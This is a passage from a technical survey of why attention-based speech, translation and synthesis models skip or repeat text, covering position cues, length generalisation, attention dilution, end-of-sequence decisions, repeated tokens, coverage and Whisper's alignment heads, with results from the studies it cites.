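In 2025, Swietojanski and colleagues at Apple reached much the same diagnosis as the TIMIT study, although they used Transformers and did not give the decoder unusually long audio. Each vector from their encoder can draw on up to 11.52 seconds of earlier audio and 0.96 seconds of later audio. Vectors near the start and end of a segment have less of this context than those in the middle, and the decoder learns to use the difference as an anchor for the order of the frames.

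To isolate this cue, the researchers used a speech detector to divide long talks from the TED-LIUM3 collection into segments. In one condition, they cut out each segment before encoding it, as in training. In the other, they encoded the continuous recording and then gave the decoder only the vectors for that segment. The words and boundaries were the same in both conditions, but in the second the edge vectors had their full context. The decoder's word error rate rose from 5.1% in the first condition to 295% in the second.

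Deletions and substitutions together cannot exceed the number of words in the reference, so an error rate this high means the decoder added at least 195 words for every 100 the speaker said. Swietojanski and colleagues found that the decoder had trouble producing the end-of-sentence token and repeatedly transcribed the same stretches of audio until it reached a preset limit.

The vectors still contained as much information about the words, but a decoder writing its own transcript could not determine the order in which to read them. When the decoder only had to choose among complete transcripts proposed by another part of the system, the error rate fell from 5.8% to 5.4% with the continuous encodings.

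This is why the decoder repeats phrases. Suppose it has just transcribed the last phrase of a segment. It needs a signal that nothing follows, which the incomplete vectors at the right edge always provided in training. Without that signal, the vectors of an earlier phrase may match the decoder's state as well as they did before. Dot-product attention does not mark positions as used, so the decoder can transcribe the earlier phrase again. It could use the text it has already written to avoid this, but it had little need to learn to do so in training.

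### What each change to the training repaired

Swietojanski and colleagues tried three changes, alone or in combination. They joined consecutive segments into longer training examples of up to two and a half minutes. They added real surrounding audio to some training examples and made it available to the encoder but not the decoder. They also added absolute positional encodings to the encoder's vectors just before cross-attention, restarting the count with each segment so that the position numbers would not grow with the length of the recording.

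The table gives word error rates on TED-LIUM3. In the last column, connectionist temporal classification (CTC) also guided the decoder. CTC labels each encoder vector with a token or a blank, so it needs no attention.

| Changes to the training | Segment cut out first | Continuous encoding | Continuous encoding with CTC guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 295% | 14.5% |
| Joined segments | 4.9% | 295% | 16.6% |
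| Joined segments and surrounding audio | 4.9% | 40.3% | 8.4% |
| Joined segments and positional encodings | 5.0% | 145% | 5.5% |
| All three | 4.9% | 5.0% | 4.5% |

Joining segments into longer training examples did not help with continuous encodings because each example still has a beginning and an end. The decoder can keep using these, however far apart they are.

Positional encodings supply the missing order, but the decoder could find it more easily from the edges present in every training example. Swietojanski and colleagues think this shortcut kept the decoder from making full use of the encodings. The transcripts became longer and more coherent, but the decoder still had difficulty stopping. An absolute encoding gives a vector's distance from the start of the segment but does not directly indicate whether the vector is the last one.

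Surrounding audio removes the shortcut from some of the training examples. The decoder then has to find the order using only the relative position information that the encoder received at its input, and this information proved too weak. The decoder produced the end token more often but also left out more words.

With both changes, the decoder has a usable position signal and training encourages it to learn that signal. The error rate is 5.0%, practically the same as for segments cut out before encoding. The experiment is convincing because it removes and restores the suspected cue while the words stay the same. In the TIMIT study, the hidden position signal could only be inferred from the way the attention failed.

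### Output length in translation

Translation models also do worse on inputs shorter or longer than those in training. Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, trained small Transformers to edit strings of 11 to 15 zeros and ones, then tested them on strings that could be shorter or longer. An answer counted as correct only if every character was right.

| Task | 0–10 characters | 11–15 characters | 16–20 characters |
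|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the string | 62.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Add a character at the end | 59.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Remove the last character | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Reverse the string | 0% | 84.4% | 0% |

Copying requires the simplest possible alignment, yet none of the longer strings came out right. Positions beyond those in the training data could explain this, but not the failures on shorter strings, whose positions all appeared in training. However, no training output ended after only a few characters. Reversal has the additional problem, described earlier, that the alignment depends on the string's length.

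Variš and Bojar divided training data for English-to-Czech translation by the length of the Czech sentence and trained a separate model on each group. Each model did best on test sentences of about the length it had been trained on, because its translations of other sentences tended to be the wrong length. For test sentences of at most ten tokens, the model trained on sentences of 71 to 80 tokens produced translations up to ten times too long.

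One test sentence states that a company does not collect its mail and closed its official headquarters in Žižkov more than six years ago. A model trained on sentences of at most ten tokens wrote a fluent Czech sentence that left out the place and the date. A model trained on sentences of 51 to 60 tokens translated the whole sentence and then repeated most of it. These errors look like the deletions and repetitions in speech recognition, although here the encoder received an ordinary sentence in full.

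The pattern was weaker when the researchers grouped the data by the length of the English source, so output length seems to matter more than input length. A model trained on pairs or triples of shorter sentences, joined to a total of 51 to 60 tokens, did about as well on long sentences as one trained on genuine sentences of that length. Joining about six very short sentences worked less well, and the translations got worse from about forty tokens on. Joined sentences teach a model to write long outputs, but they contain no grammatical links longer than the original sentences.

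Joining examples worked much better in translation than in Apple's experiment. The translation model's main problem was that it had never seen outputs of that length, and joined sentences supply them. Apple's decoder had instead lost a cue, which every joined example still has at both ends.

### Positions that training rarely reached

All these failures produce missing or repeated text, but they have at least three causes. One is a position signal whose value rarely or never occurred in training. This is why the TIMIT baseline fails, and it also affects Transformers with explicit positional encodings. A training text of 200 tokens provides an example of each position from 1 to 200, so low positions occur in every text and high ones only in the longest.

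*Investigating Length Issues in Document-level Machine Translation* (Peng, Bawden and Yvon, 2024) studied this with NLLB, an encoder-decoder translation model with absolute encodings. The model translated the same English talks into French in pieces of different lengths, so that the content stayed the same. On one set of talks, NLLB scored 45.1 BLEU when it translated sentence by sentence, 33.9 with pieces of up to 256 tokens and 14.6 with pieces of up to 512. Much of the loss came from missing text. BLEU multiplies the score by a factor below 1 if the translation is too short, and this factor fell from 0.97 to 0.44. The share of translations that repeated a long phrase also rose, from 4% with pieces of up to 256 tokens to 66% with 1,024.

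The team then trained NLLB further on pieces of up to 1,024 tokens. For some versions, they shifted the position numbers at random so that the model trained on all positions equally often. When most of the training pieces were fairly short, the shifting raised the score by 7.8 points on test pieces of 1,024 tokens and by 8.8 points on pieces of 1,600. The gain was at most 3.3 points when the training data already contained a balanced mix of lengths. Rare positions were therefore part of the problem, but translations still got worse as the pieces got longer, even at lengths and positions covered in training. In most comparisons, the model also translated the same sentence worse when it came late in a piece.

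Smaller experiments support the same conclusion. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) describes a method that gives each training input randomly chosen position numbers in increasing order. For example, four tokens might have the positions 3, 17, 58 and 112. The model then learns to use the order of the numbers without expecting them to be consecutive. The researchers trained models on sequences of at most 40 tokens and could test them on up to 500 without using position numbers they hadn't seen in training. The method clearly outperformed earlier encodings.

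Training on every position number that appears in longer inputs does not fully solve the problem, though. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports experiments on tasks such as checking whether a string has an odd number of ones. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training covered every position in the tests, and accuracy on longer strings improved considerably but remained imperfect. Removing the positional encodings had a similar effect. Something other than unfamiliar positions must cause the remaining errors.

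Large language models without separate cross-attention have the same problem to a lesser degree. Peng and colleagues also tested TowerBase, which uses relative positional encodings. On the same talks, it scored 42.9 with pieces of up to 512 tokens, almost as high as sentence by sentence, but only 24.0 with 2,048. Shifting the position numbers in training made hardly any difference. In *Doc2FRC*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) still found repeated phrases and declining quality when such models translate whole documents. They divide the documents into chunks of 256 to 512 tokens for both training and translation, so that inputs are no longer than those in training. Dividing the documents raised one model's BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.0 for translations out of English even before any training on such chunks, but it made no difference for translations into English.

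### Attention spread over too many positions

The location-aware network on TIMIT suffered from dilution, in which many small weights on wrong positions together outweigh the weight on the correct position, even if the correct position has the highest score.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a limit on how sharp the attention can remain. If the gap between the highest and the lowest score never exceeds δ, then no position among n can have a weight above

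exp(δ) / n

For any fixed δ, this bound goes to zero as the input grows. They also proved that the gap δ between scores is always limited in a Transformer with a finite vocabulary, so its attention must eventually spread out. How soon this happens depends on δ. In Gemma 2B, a language model from Google, δ averaged 5.69 across the attention heads for an input of about 4,000 tokens.

The next table shows what a gap of 5.69 allows in the best case, where one position has the highest score and all the others have the lowest.

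| Input positions | Weight on the correct position |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.86 |
| 500 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 |

To keep the weight at 0.86, the gap would have to grow by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) with each tenfold increase in input length. Training on short inputs does little to prepare the network for this because the scores almost stop changing once one position has nearly all the weight.

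Veličković and colleagues saw this happen in a small network with one attention head, which had to find the largest item in a set. They trained it on sets of at most 16 items, where it attended almost entirely to the largest one. As they repeatedly doubled the set size, the attention weights gradually became almost uniform.

It is harder to say how much dilution contributes to bad translations. *Addressing the Length Bias Problem in Document-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) measured the entropy of the attention weights, which is higher when the weight is spread more evenly. The entropy averaged 2.65 for single sentences and 4.0 for documents of 512 tokens. If it was computed with natural logarithms, these values correspond to weight spread evenly over about 14 and 55 positions.

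To counteract the effect, Zhang and colleagues multiplied all the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input length, the rate the table shows is needed. On speeches from the European Parliament, this raised the BLEU score only from 33.6 to 33.7. Training on a more varied mix of lengths instead raised it to 34.4, and using both gave 34.3. Dilution therefore seems to have been a minor problem for documents within the training range. The comparison doesn't show how much it matters for longer documents, because they split any document of more than 512 tokens before translating it.

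Training on long inputs does not remove the problem either. In *Beyond the Utterance*, Flynn and Ragni (2026) trained speech recognisers on sequences of up to an hour. This had long been impractical because the computation needed for self-attention grows with the square of the sequence length. Their models have an encoder and a CTC output layer but no decoder. On a difficult set of business calls, recognition improved with up to 21.8 minutes of context.

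On a radio programme whose episodes contain several unrelated stories, models with sine and cosine position encodings, or no position encodings, got worse once the context exceeded 1.4 minutes, and made more errors with an hour of context than with ten seconds. Rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, worked better. But all the models made more errors when Flynn and Ragni surrounded a talk with unrelated talks, and training on joined recordings did not fix this. The positions and lengths had occurred in training, so the irrelevant audio must have interfered. Flynn and Ragni observed this in self-attention and did not measure whether the weights had spread out, but the extra errors are what one would expect from dilution.

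### Knowing when to stop

An encoder-decoder must learn from its training data when to produce the end token. If it relies only on the output lengths seen in training or on the end of the audio, it will stop at the wrong time when those cues are misleading. It may leave out the rest of the input or continue after the output has covered all of it.

In Apple's experiment, a decoder with positional encodings but no surrounding audio in training had an error rate of 145% when it worked alone and 5.5% with guidance from CTC. Swietojanski and colleagues had predicted such an improvement because this decoder wrote coherent text and mainly failed to stop. With surrounding audio but no positional encodings, the decoder stopped by itself more often, but guidance only reduced the error rate to 8.4%. CTC also evaluates the words and their order, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect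 of stopping. Still, the decoder that did worse alone did better with guidance, so the abilities to read the frames in order and to stop must be at least partly separate.

Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, more strictly separated the content of the output from the decision to stop by training some networks without an end token. In the tests, they let every network generate past the correct length and then cut its output at the best place, so they judged only the content.

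The simplest task was to close two kinds of brackets in the right order. Recurrent networks without attention were trained on strings of about 100 symbols and tested on strings of about 1,000. The score, which measures how often a network clearly preferred the correct closing bracket, was 0.60 for networks that had learned to predict the end of a string and 0.86 for those that had not. With deeper nesting and longer strings, the first group scored 0.68 and the second at least 0.96.

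Learning when to stop had therefore made the networks worse at choosing the next symbol. Networks trained with an end token arranged their hidden states by position in the string, apparently because they needed the position to predict the end. On longer strings, the states moved beyond their training range and the networks no longer updated them correctly, which may explain the worse predictions. A missing stop signal and an untrained position signal can thus both arise because learning when to stop encourages a network to track position.

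Newman and colleagues found a similar effect on SCAN, the command set that eSCAN builds on. Networks trained with an end token did up to 40% worse on long outputs than networks trained without one, even though the researchers again chose the stopping point. Once the end token became the most probable output, the hidden state hardly changed, so forcing the network to continue did not produce the remaining actions. In German–English translation, training without the end token helped less consistently.

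## What happens when the same content occurs twice?

Suppose a network is copying the sequence A B A C. It has just written an A and must next write the item that follows A in the input. Content-based attention can find this item if each encoder state also contains information about the item before it, as the states of a recurrent encoder do. But B and C both follow an A, so they get the same score.

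| Position | Item | Score | Weight | Score with position term | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 2 | B | 5 | 0.497 | 5 | 0.119 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 4 | C | 5 | 0.497 | 7 | 0.879 |

When the scores depend only on content, the context vector is an even blend of B and C. Sharpening the attention by multiplying all the scores by ten would remove the little weight the two As have, but B and C would still get half each. In the last two columns, the decoder has just written the second A, and a position-dependent term adds 2 to the score of C, which makes C's weight about 7.4 times as large as B's.

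### How a harmless tie loses the place

A tie in attention weights does no harm at the current step if both positions hold the same vector. Suppose the decoder is about to write the first A, the encoder states at positions 1 and 3 are identical, and each gets half the weight. The context vector is then the same as if position 1 had received all the weight, and the decoder correctly writes A.

See, Liu and Manning (2017) saw such ties in *Get To The Point*, using a network that summarises news articles. The network can copy words from the article or choose them from its vocabulary. When it copies, a word's probability is the sum of the attention weights on all its occurrences, so two mentions of a name with a weight of 0.45 each give it the same probability as one mention with a weight of 0.9. The network often copied a word while attending to several of its occurrences.

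At the next step, the decoder should write B, but its state records only that it has just written an A, not which one, so B and C tie. If it writes C, it skips B and the second A. If it writes B, it continues to the second A, where B and C tie again, and writing B there can start the loop A B A B A B.

Repeated words also lead to miscounts. In "really, really, really tired", the word "really" is followed by another "really" twice and by "tired" once. Suppose a decoder has no information about its position in the input and picks one of these three continuations at random. After each "really", it writes another with probability 2/3 and "tired" with probability 1/3. It writes three on average, but it writes exactly three only 15% of the time and just one a third of the time.

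### When context separates the copies

Repeated items rarely have identical encoder states in practice, because each state also contains information about neighbouring items. In A B A C, the first A has nothing before it and the second follows a B. If the decoder's state retains the last two items written, the decoder can look for what follows "B A" instead of what follows "A", and only C fits.

The network can find a position by comparing the context around it, as long as that stretch of context occurs only once. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) describes a way for a Transformer to copy text that requires that no run of n tokens appear twice in the input. The smaller the vocabulary, the larger n has to be. In a random string of 50 letters, runs of three letters produce only 0.06 matching pairs on average, while in a random string of 50 zeros and ones, even runs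 of ten symbols produce 0.8.

Local context cannot distinguish the middle copies in a long row of "really", since each has the same word on both sides. The encoder would have to track how far each copy is from the beginning or end of the row, or count positions. Such a count would probably fail beyond the range seen in training, as in the TIMIT baseline.

Differences between the encoder states for copies of the same word help only if the decoder's state contains something to match them with. For example, the encoder may mark a word as the fourth copy, but the decoder can find it reliably only if its own state records that it has already written three.

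### Repeated words in speech synthesis

Battenberg, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Unbounded Length Generalization in Autoregressive Transformer-Based Text-to-Speech*, tested this directly. They used three sentences, each with one word that they repeated between one and nine times, which gave 27 phrases:

- I am [really], super duper tired.
- My phone number is 1, 800, [9], 2.
- Wow! That's [pretty] good!

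The baseline used by Battenberg and colleagues follows the design of T5, an encoder-decoder Transformer originally built for text. Its self-attention uses the distances between positions, but its cross-attention does not, because there is no ready-made distance between a moment in the speech and a position in the text. They consider this missing distance information a major reason why attention-based speech synthesisers are unreliable.

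The baseline made errors on 14 of the 27 phrases. Most were off by one copy, and some occurred with only two copies of the word. Errors tended to grow with the number of copies, and one phrase with nine copies came out with 52. The baseline had trained on recordings of up to 9.6 seconds but also made mistakes when its speech was shorter than that, so repetition can break the alignment even at lengths seen in training.

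A second model, which had nearly the same architecture but also tracked a position in the text that could only move forwards, made no errors. Like the extra 2 points for C in the first example, this position allowed identical words to get different scores, depending on their distance from it. Three sentences are too few to show how often such errors occur in ordinary text. But the difference between 14 errors and none is large for two such similar models, so the missing location information is the most likely cause.

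### Coverage

An earlier remedy was to give the attention a record of what it had already used. Phrase-based translation systems kept a list of the source words they had translated and stopped when it included every word. Attention models had no such list. *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (Tu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) shows a Chinese sentence in which the model translated the word for "close" twice and left out the word for "be forced to".

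They added a coverage value for each source word. In its simplest form, it is the total attention the word has received so far:

C_st = C_{s−1,t} + α_st / Φ_t

Here Φ_t is the number of output words that source word t should produce, called its fertility. A small network predicts this number from the encoder state. The additive score gets coverage as an additional input:

a_st = vᵀ tanh(W h_{s−1} + U h_t + V C_{s−1,t})

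Unlike location-aware attention, coverage adds up the weights from all earlier steps, so a word remains marked after attention moves elsewhere. Tu and colleagues also tried a version in which a small recurrent network updates a vector of ten coverage values for each word.

| Model | Average BLEU | Alignment error |
|---|---|---|
| No coverage | 28.3 | 0.547 |
| Total attention, with all fertilities set to 1 | 29.4 | 0.536 |
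| Total attention with predicted fertility | 29.9 | 0.521 |
| Ten learned coverage values | 30.1 | 0.505 |

Two people also checked translations of 200 sentences. Without coverage, the model failed to translate 25.0% of the source words and translated 4.5% more often than necessary. With the learned coverage values, these shares fell to 16.7% and 2.7%. In a sentence about a basketball player's injury, the model without coverage left out the final clause, which gave his team's record as four wins and eight losses. The model with coverage apparently attended to the clause but mistranslated it as "with a team in the period of 4 to 8".

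Coverage helped less in a later comparison. *Modeling Past and Future for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reports that a baseline for Chinese–English translation left out 8.8% of the source words and repeated 1.7%. Adding coverage reduced these figures to 7.7% and 1.5%. This baseline made far fewer errors than the earlier one, although the evaluators and sentences were also different.

In summarisation, See and colleagues found that making coverage available to the attention was not enough. They added the total of the earlier weights to the score, but the network repeated itself as much as before. It improved only when they also added a loss for attending to the same place again:

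min(α_s1, C_{s−1,1}) + … + min(α_sT, C_{s−1,T})

Suppose there are two input positions and the first step gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the second step uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. If the second step uses 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the loss is 0.2. The loss does not penalise positions that the network never attends to, because a summary is supposed to leave out some of the input.

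See and colleagues added coverage for about the last 1% of training time. The coverage loss fell from about 0.5 to 0.2, and the summaries then contained about as many repeated phrases as human-written ones. The summaries' ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human one, rose from 36.4 to 39.5.

Coverage can preserve a clear alignment but cannot create one from a tie. Suppose each unit of coverage lowers a score by 2 in the A B A C example. If the attention has moved through the first three positions one at a time, B has a coverage of 1 and C has none. Their scores are then 3 and 5, and C gets 0.88 of the weight. But if the attention was split evenly between the two As at the first step, each A has a coverage of 0.5, while B and C have none and still tie at the second step.

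### When the decoder needs a second look

Attending to the same input word twice is sometimes correct. The French for "does not eat" is "ne mange pas", so the decoder may need to attend to "not" when it produces "ne" and again when it produces "pas". Given the command "run twice", it may need to attend to "run" for both actions. Coverage can discourage the decoder from attending to the same word again.

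*Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization* (2018) uses a particularly strict form of coverage. When the system compares possible summaries, it penalises those in which any input token has received more than 1.0 of attention in total. In translation, this rule could penalise a correct output. If "not" received a weight of 0.8 for each of the French words "ne" and "pas", its total would be 1.6, and the translation would be penalised for the extra 0.6.

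Fertility is meant to prevent this by allowing some words more attention than others. But Tu and colleagues limited it to two output words per input word, and in their example one Chinese word corresponds to three English words, "were forced to". The limit is not strict, because the model learns during training how strongly coverage affects the attention score.

Tu and colleagues also tried a stricter version, with a loss that pushed the total attention on each word towards its predicted fertility. This slightly improved the alignments but consistently made the translations worse. They explain that an encoder state also contains information about the surrounding words, so it may be useful for the decoder to attend to it again after translating the word itself. See and colleagues found that doubling the weight of the coverage loss made their network worse at predicting the correct words, and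 that using coverage from the start of training reduced the quality of the summaries. This evidence of harm is indirect, since neither team counted how often coverage stopped the decoder from returning to a word when it needed to.

Another approach is to limit repetition in the output directly. In *Cutting-off Redundant Repeating Generations for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (Suzuki and Nagata, 2017), the encoder estimates the maximum number of times each word may occur in the summary, and the decoder uses these estimates to control what it writes. The decoder can therefore repeat a word that should occur twice, regardless of where its attention points. However, the estimates do not help it track its position in the input.

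*Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) introduced CopyNet, a network that does help with this. After CopyNet writes a word that also occurs in the input, its decoder receives a sum of the encoder states at that word's positions, weighted in proportion to the probability that the network copied the word from each position. Gu and colleagues call this a selective read.

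Suppose CopyNet has just copied an A from the input A B A C, with probabilities of 0.72 for position 1 and 0.08 for position 3. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The decoder then receives mostly the state from position 1, which contains information about its location, and can learn to continue at position 2. If the two probabilities were equal, the decoder would receive an even blend of the two states and could not determine where to continue. Gu and colleagues found that the weights were often concentrated on one occurrence.

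"Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning" tests CopyNet on artificial rules that keep, delete or duplicate parts of the input. Each part is a random sequence of up to 15 symbols, and an output counts as correct only if every symbol is right.

| What the output keeps | No attention | Attention | CopyNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 100% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| x once | 3.3% | 69.4% | 93.7% |
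| x twice | 1.5% | 22.3% | 98.3% |
| x but not y | 2.9% | 40.7% | 68.2% |
| Both x and y | 0.0% | 2.6% | 77.5% |

To write x twice, the decoder has to go through the same part of the input again. Ordinary attention was much less accurate at this than at copying x once, while CopyNet had no such difficulty. CopyNet's selective read does not mark any position as used, so it allows a second pass. But CopyNet can also copy words directly from the input, which ordinary attention cannot, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the selective read. The experiment also tests repeated output more than repeated input, because the symbols came from a vocabulary of 1,000 and most inputs contained few duplicates.

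### Copying unique and repeated tokens

Later studies compared inputs with and without repetition more directly, but in decoder-only Transformers, which process the input and output as one sequence and have no cross-attention. The same ties can occur in these models because their self-attention still has to find the right place in the input.

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) wanted to predict which tasks a Transformer can learn on short inputs and then perform on longer ones. They defined RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations are easy for Transformer layers to carry out. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but can't do other arithmetic with positions. They conjectured that a Transformer will probably handle longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

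A RASP-L program can copy a sequence in which no token repeats by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and writing the token that followed it. An attention head that does this is called an induction head. When a sequence contains only two different symbols, the current one has many earlier occurrences, so the model must instead look back by a distance that depends on the length of the input. This requires a kind of arithmetic that RASP-L excludes.

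The experiments matched this prediction. Models trained to copy up to 40 unique tokens copied 50 perfectly, while models trained on sequences made from only two symbols failed on longer ones. Zhou and colleagues had shifted the training examples to different positions, so untrained position numbers do not explain the failure. Variš and Bojar's encoder-decoder models also failed to copy longer strings of zeros and ones, although they had to handle unfamiliar output lengths as well.

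*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) proposes running the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder inputs. On tasks including copying with repeated tokens, this approach worked better on longer inputs than the methods it was compared with.

Large language models have seen far more text than these small models, so they might have learned to avoid the problem. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models copied strings of up to 50 characters almost perfectly, even when characters repeated. The researchers then asked them to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of randomised "lorem ipsum"-style placeholder text, which has little meaning to help a model choose between two possible continuations.

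They called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it in different parts of the paragraph, like A in A B A C. Across all the models, copying errors began almost exclusively at ambiguous tokens. Some errors were brief, but in others the model inserted a long stretch of text and never returned to the original passage. The models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly, so they could follow the instruction. The result is weaker evidence for the tie explanation if ambiguous tokens made up most of the text, because errors would then often start at them by chance.

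More training did not remove the problem. Veitsman and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 to copy sequences of up to 100 tokens and tested it on sequences of 101 to 200. It copied unique tokens perfectly but made errors when tokens repeated. To confirm that copying unique tokens relies on matching content, they disabled the model's induction heads, and accuracy fell to zero. Disabling the heads that instead look for the preceding token had no effect.

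GPT-2 also learned to find what follows the first of several identical tokens, and this worked on the longer inputs. It did not learn to do the same for the last one. In A B A C, the second A can attend to the first and be marked as a repetition, which leaves the first A as the only one without a mark. But tokens in a decoder-only model can't attend to later ones, so nothing marks an A as the last. A bidirectional encoder should be able to mark the last occurrence as easily as the first.

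### Loops from the input and loops from the output

A decoder can get stuck in a loop because it has lost track of its position in the input, as Apple's speech recogniser did on continuous recordings. Giving the decoder a usable position signal stopped those loops, so losing track of position must have been their main cause.

The decoder's own output can also sustain a loop. After repeating a phrase several times, the decoder may assign a high probability to repeating it again, whatever the input contains. If it always chooses the most probable token and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same sequence forever. Random sampling can break the loop by selecting a different token.

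Both may have contributed to the output with 52 copies instead of nine. If the decoder had only lost its place among the nine copies, it would have continued with another copy 8/9 of the time, by the same reasoning as in the example with three. It would then have reached 52 copies in about one in 400 attempts, which makes this an unlikely accident given that only three of the test phrases had nine copies. This rough calculation suggests that the growing row of repetitions also made it harder for the decoder to stop.

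*Experience-Calibrated Contrastive Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based Text-to-Speech* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure how much a speech synthesiser relies on the text at each moment. The synthesisers in the study are language models that predict short units of sound one after another. For each unit, the researchers compared the model's normal prediction with its prediction from the same preceding sound without the text. If a unit has a probability of 0.6 with the text and 0.2 without it, the text made that unit three times as likely.

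They applied this measure to the synthesiser CosyVoice2 on a difficult test set. On average, the text made the chosen unit about 2.7 times as likely just before the first error in an utterance, compared with about 3.5 times just before the preceding correct character. Over each whole character, the factor was about 3.1 for wrong characters and 3.0 for correct ones. The text's influence therefore dipped when an error began and then recovered, but the speech could still remain wrong.

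Liu and colleagues think that once the sound deviates from the text, it counteracts the text's influence, so even a normal amount of that influence may not bring the speech back to the right place. In their account, an error starts when the chosen sound has too little support from the text, and it continues partly because of the model's own earlier output.

On average, the measure did not stay low throughout the errors, as it should have if the synthesiser had mostly ignored the text. This result fits a model that is still following the text, but from the wrong place. However, the averages also include skipped and mispronounced words, and could hide a few loops that the output alone kept going. The timing is also approximate because it comes from a speech recogniser, and Liu and colleagues do not regard the dip as proof of what causes the errors.

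Liu and colleagues also increased the text's influence by raising the scores of sounds that the text made more likely. This reduced the character error rate on the difficult set from 8.1% to 6.9% for CosyVoice2 and from 26.3% to 14.3% for another synthesiser, Llasa. Making CosyVoice2's choices less random, without changing the text's influence, reduced its rate to 7.3%, so some of the errors probably began with an unlucky random choice. When they instead scored the most likely sounds only by how much more likely the text made them, the error rate rose to 8.7% and the synthesiser produced about a third fewer units of sound. The preceding sound can keep an error going, but the model also needs it to pronounce words at a normal length.

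## Can attention weights be read as the alignment?

When a decoder puts most of its weight on "field" while writing "champ", the weight can be read as a sign that "champ" translates "field" or that the decoder chose "champ" because of "field". Either claim can be true without the other. The first is about the correspondence between input and output, and a subtitling program that needs the time of each word relies only on this one. The second is about the cause of the model's choice, which matters to anyone trying to explain a mistake.

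### Alignment heads in Whisper

The best evidence for the first claim comes from the speech recogniser Whisper. Its medium version has 24 decoder layers with 16 cross-attention heads each, so every transcript comes with 384 attention matrices. Nobody trained these heads to mark word boundaries, but Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, found that some of them do so accurately. Their method requires no further training:

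1. Whisper transcribes the recording as usual.
2. The researchers split the transcript into characters and feed them to the decoder one at a time, ignoring its predictions. This technique, teacher forcing, gives one row of attention per character. Whisper normally writes whole words or large parts of words, so its usual rows are fewer and blurrier.
3. A score ranks the 384 heads for this recording, and the ten highest stay.
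4. Dynamic time warping searches the average of these ten matrices for the path that collects the most attention while moving only forwards through the text and the audio. A word ends where the path leaves its last character.

A head's score is the sum of the norms of all rows and columns in its attention matrix, where a norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

| Attention pattern | Row norms | Column norms | Score |
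|---|---|---|---|
| Each character on its own frame | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| All characters on the same frame | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Each character spread over all frames | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The rows reward concentrated attention, and the columns reward characters that do not share frames.

Yeh and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of predicted word endings that are correct with the share of true endings that the method finds. A predicted ending counts as correct if the word is right and the time is within a set tolerance. These are the results on TIMIT.

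| Heads | Decoder input | F1 at 50 ms | F1 at 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head, chosen with the answers | characters | 90.4 | 96.3 |
| Best single head, chosen with the answers | word pieces | 76.0 | 93.4 |
| Ten filtered heads | characters | 80.7 | 94.7 |
| All heads in the upper half of the decoder | word pieces | 64.0 | 87.6 |
| Whisper's own fixed set of heads | word pieces | 41.2 | 67.1 |

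A conventional alignment tool, the Montreal Forced Aligner, scored 91.0 at 50 milliseconds. The best head comes close, but Yeh and colleagues chose it separately for each recording by comparing all 384 heads with the true boundaries, so some of its accuracy may be luck. Luck cannot explain all of it, because the same 20 heads supplied the best one in 95% of the recordings. The figure that matters in practice is 80.7, because the filter does not use the true boundaries. The gap between 80.7 and 41.2 reflects both the choice of heads and the use of characters.

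Most of the 384 heads do not align anything, and averaging all of them gave an F1 of only 42.4, even with characters. A high score does not guarantee that a head aligns well. The highest-scoring head was never the best one on TIMIT, and it reached an F1 of 35.2 when used alone. Several heads move through the recording in order without changing position at the word boundaries, so averaging ten heads is safer than relying on any one of them.

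Yeh and colleagues found no small set of heads that worked for every recording. Training can create such a set, as Wagner and colleagues showed with ten supervised heads. CrisperWhisper, an earlier system from Wagner's team, also has supervised heads. Yeh and colleagues' untrained method did better than CrisperWhisper on TIMIT (83.3 against 74.0) and about equally well on recorded meetings (65.3 against 64.9). The comparison left out CrisperWhisper's separate treatment of pauses, and this may have lowered its accuracy.

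The method also makes two assumptions about the alignment. The column norms favour heads that attend to each part of the audio once, and the warping forces the path to move forwards. A matrix with one large weight per row and column scores 8 in the example above whatever order the weights are in, so the correct order comes entirely from the warping. A correct transcript of speech satisfies both assumptions, but a translation may not, and a transcript from a decoder that repeats a phrase in a loop does not. The warping would assign the repeated phrase to later audio, and the timestamps would still look orderly.

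### Word alignments in translation

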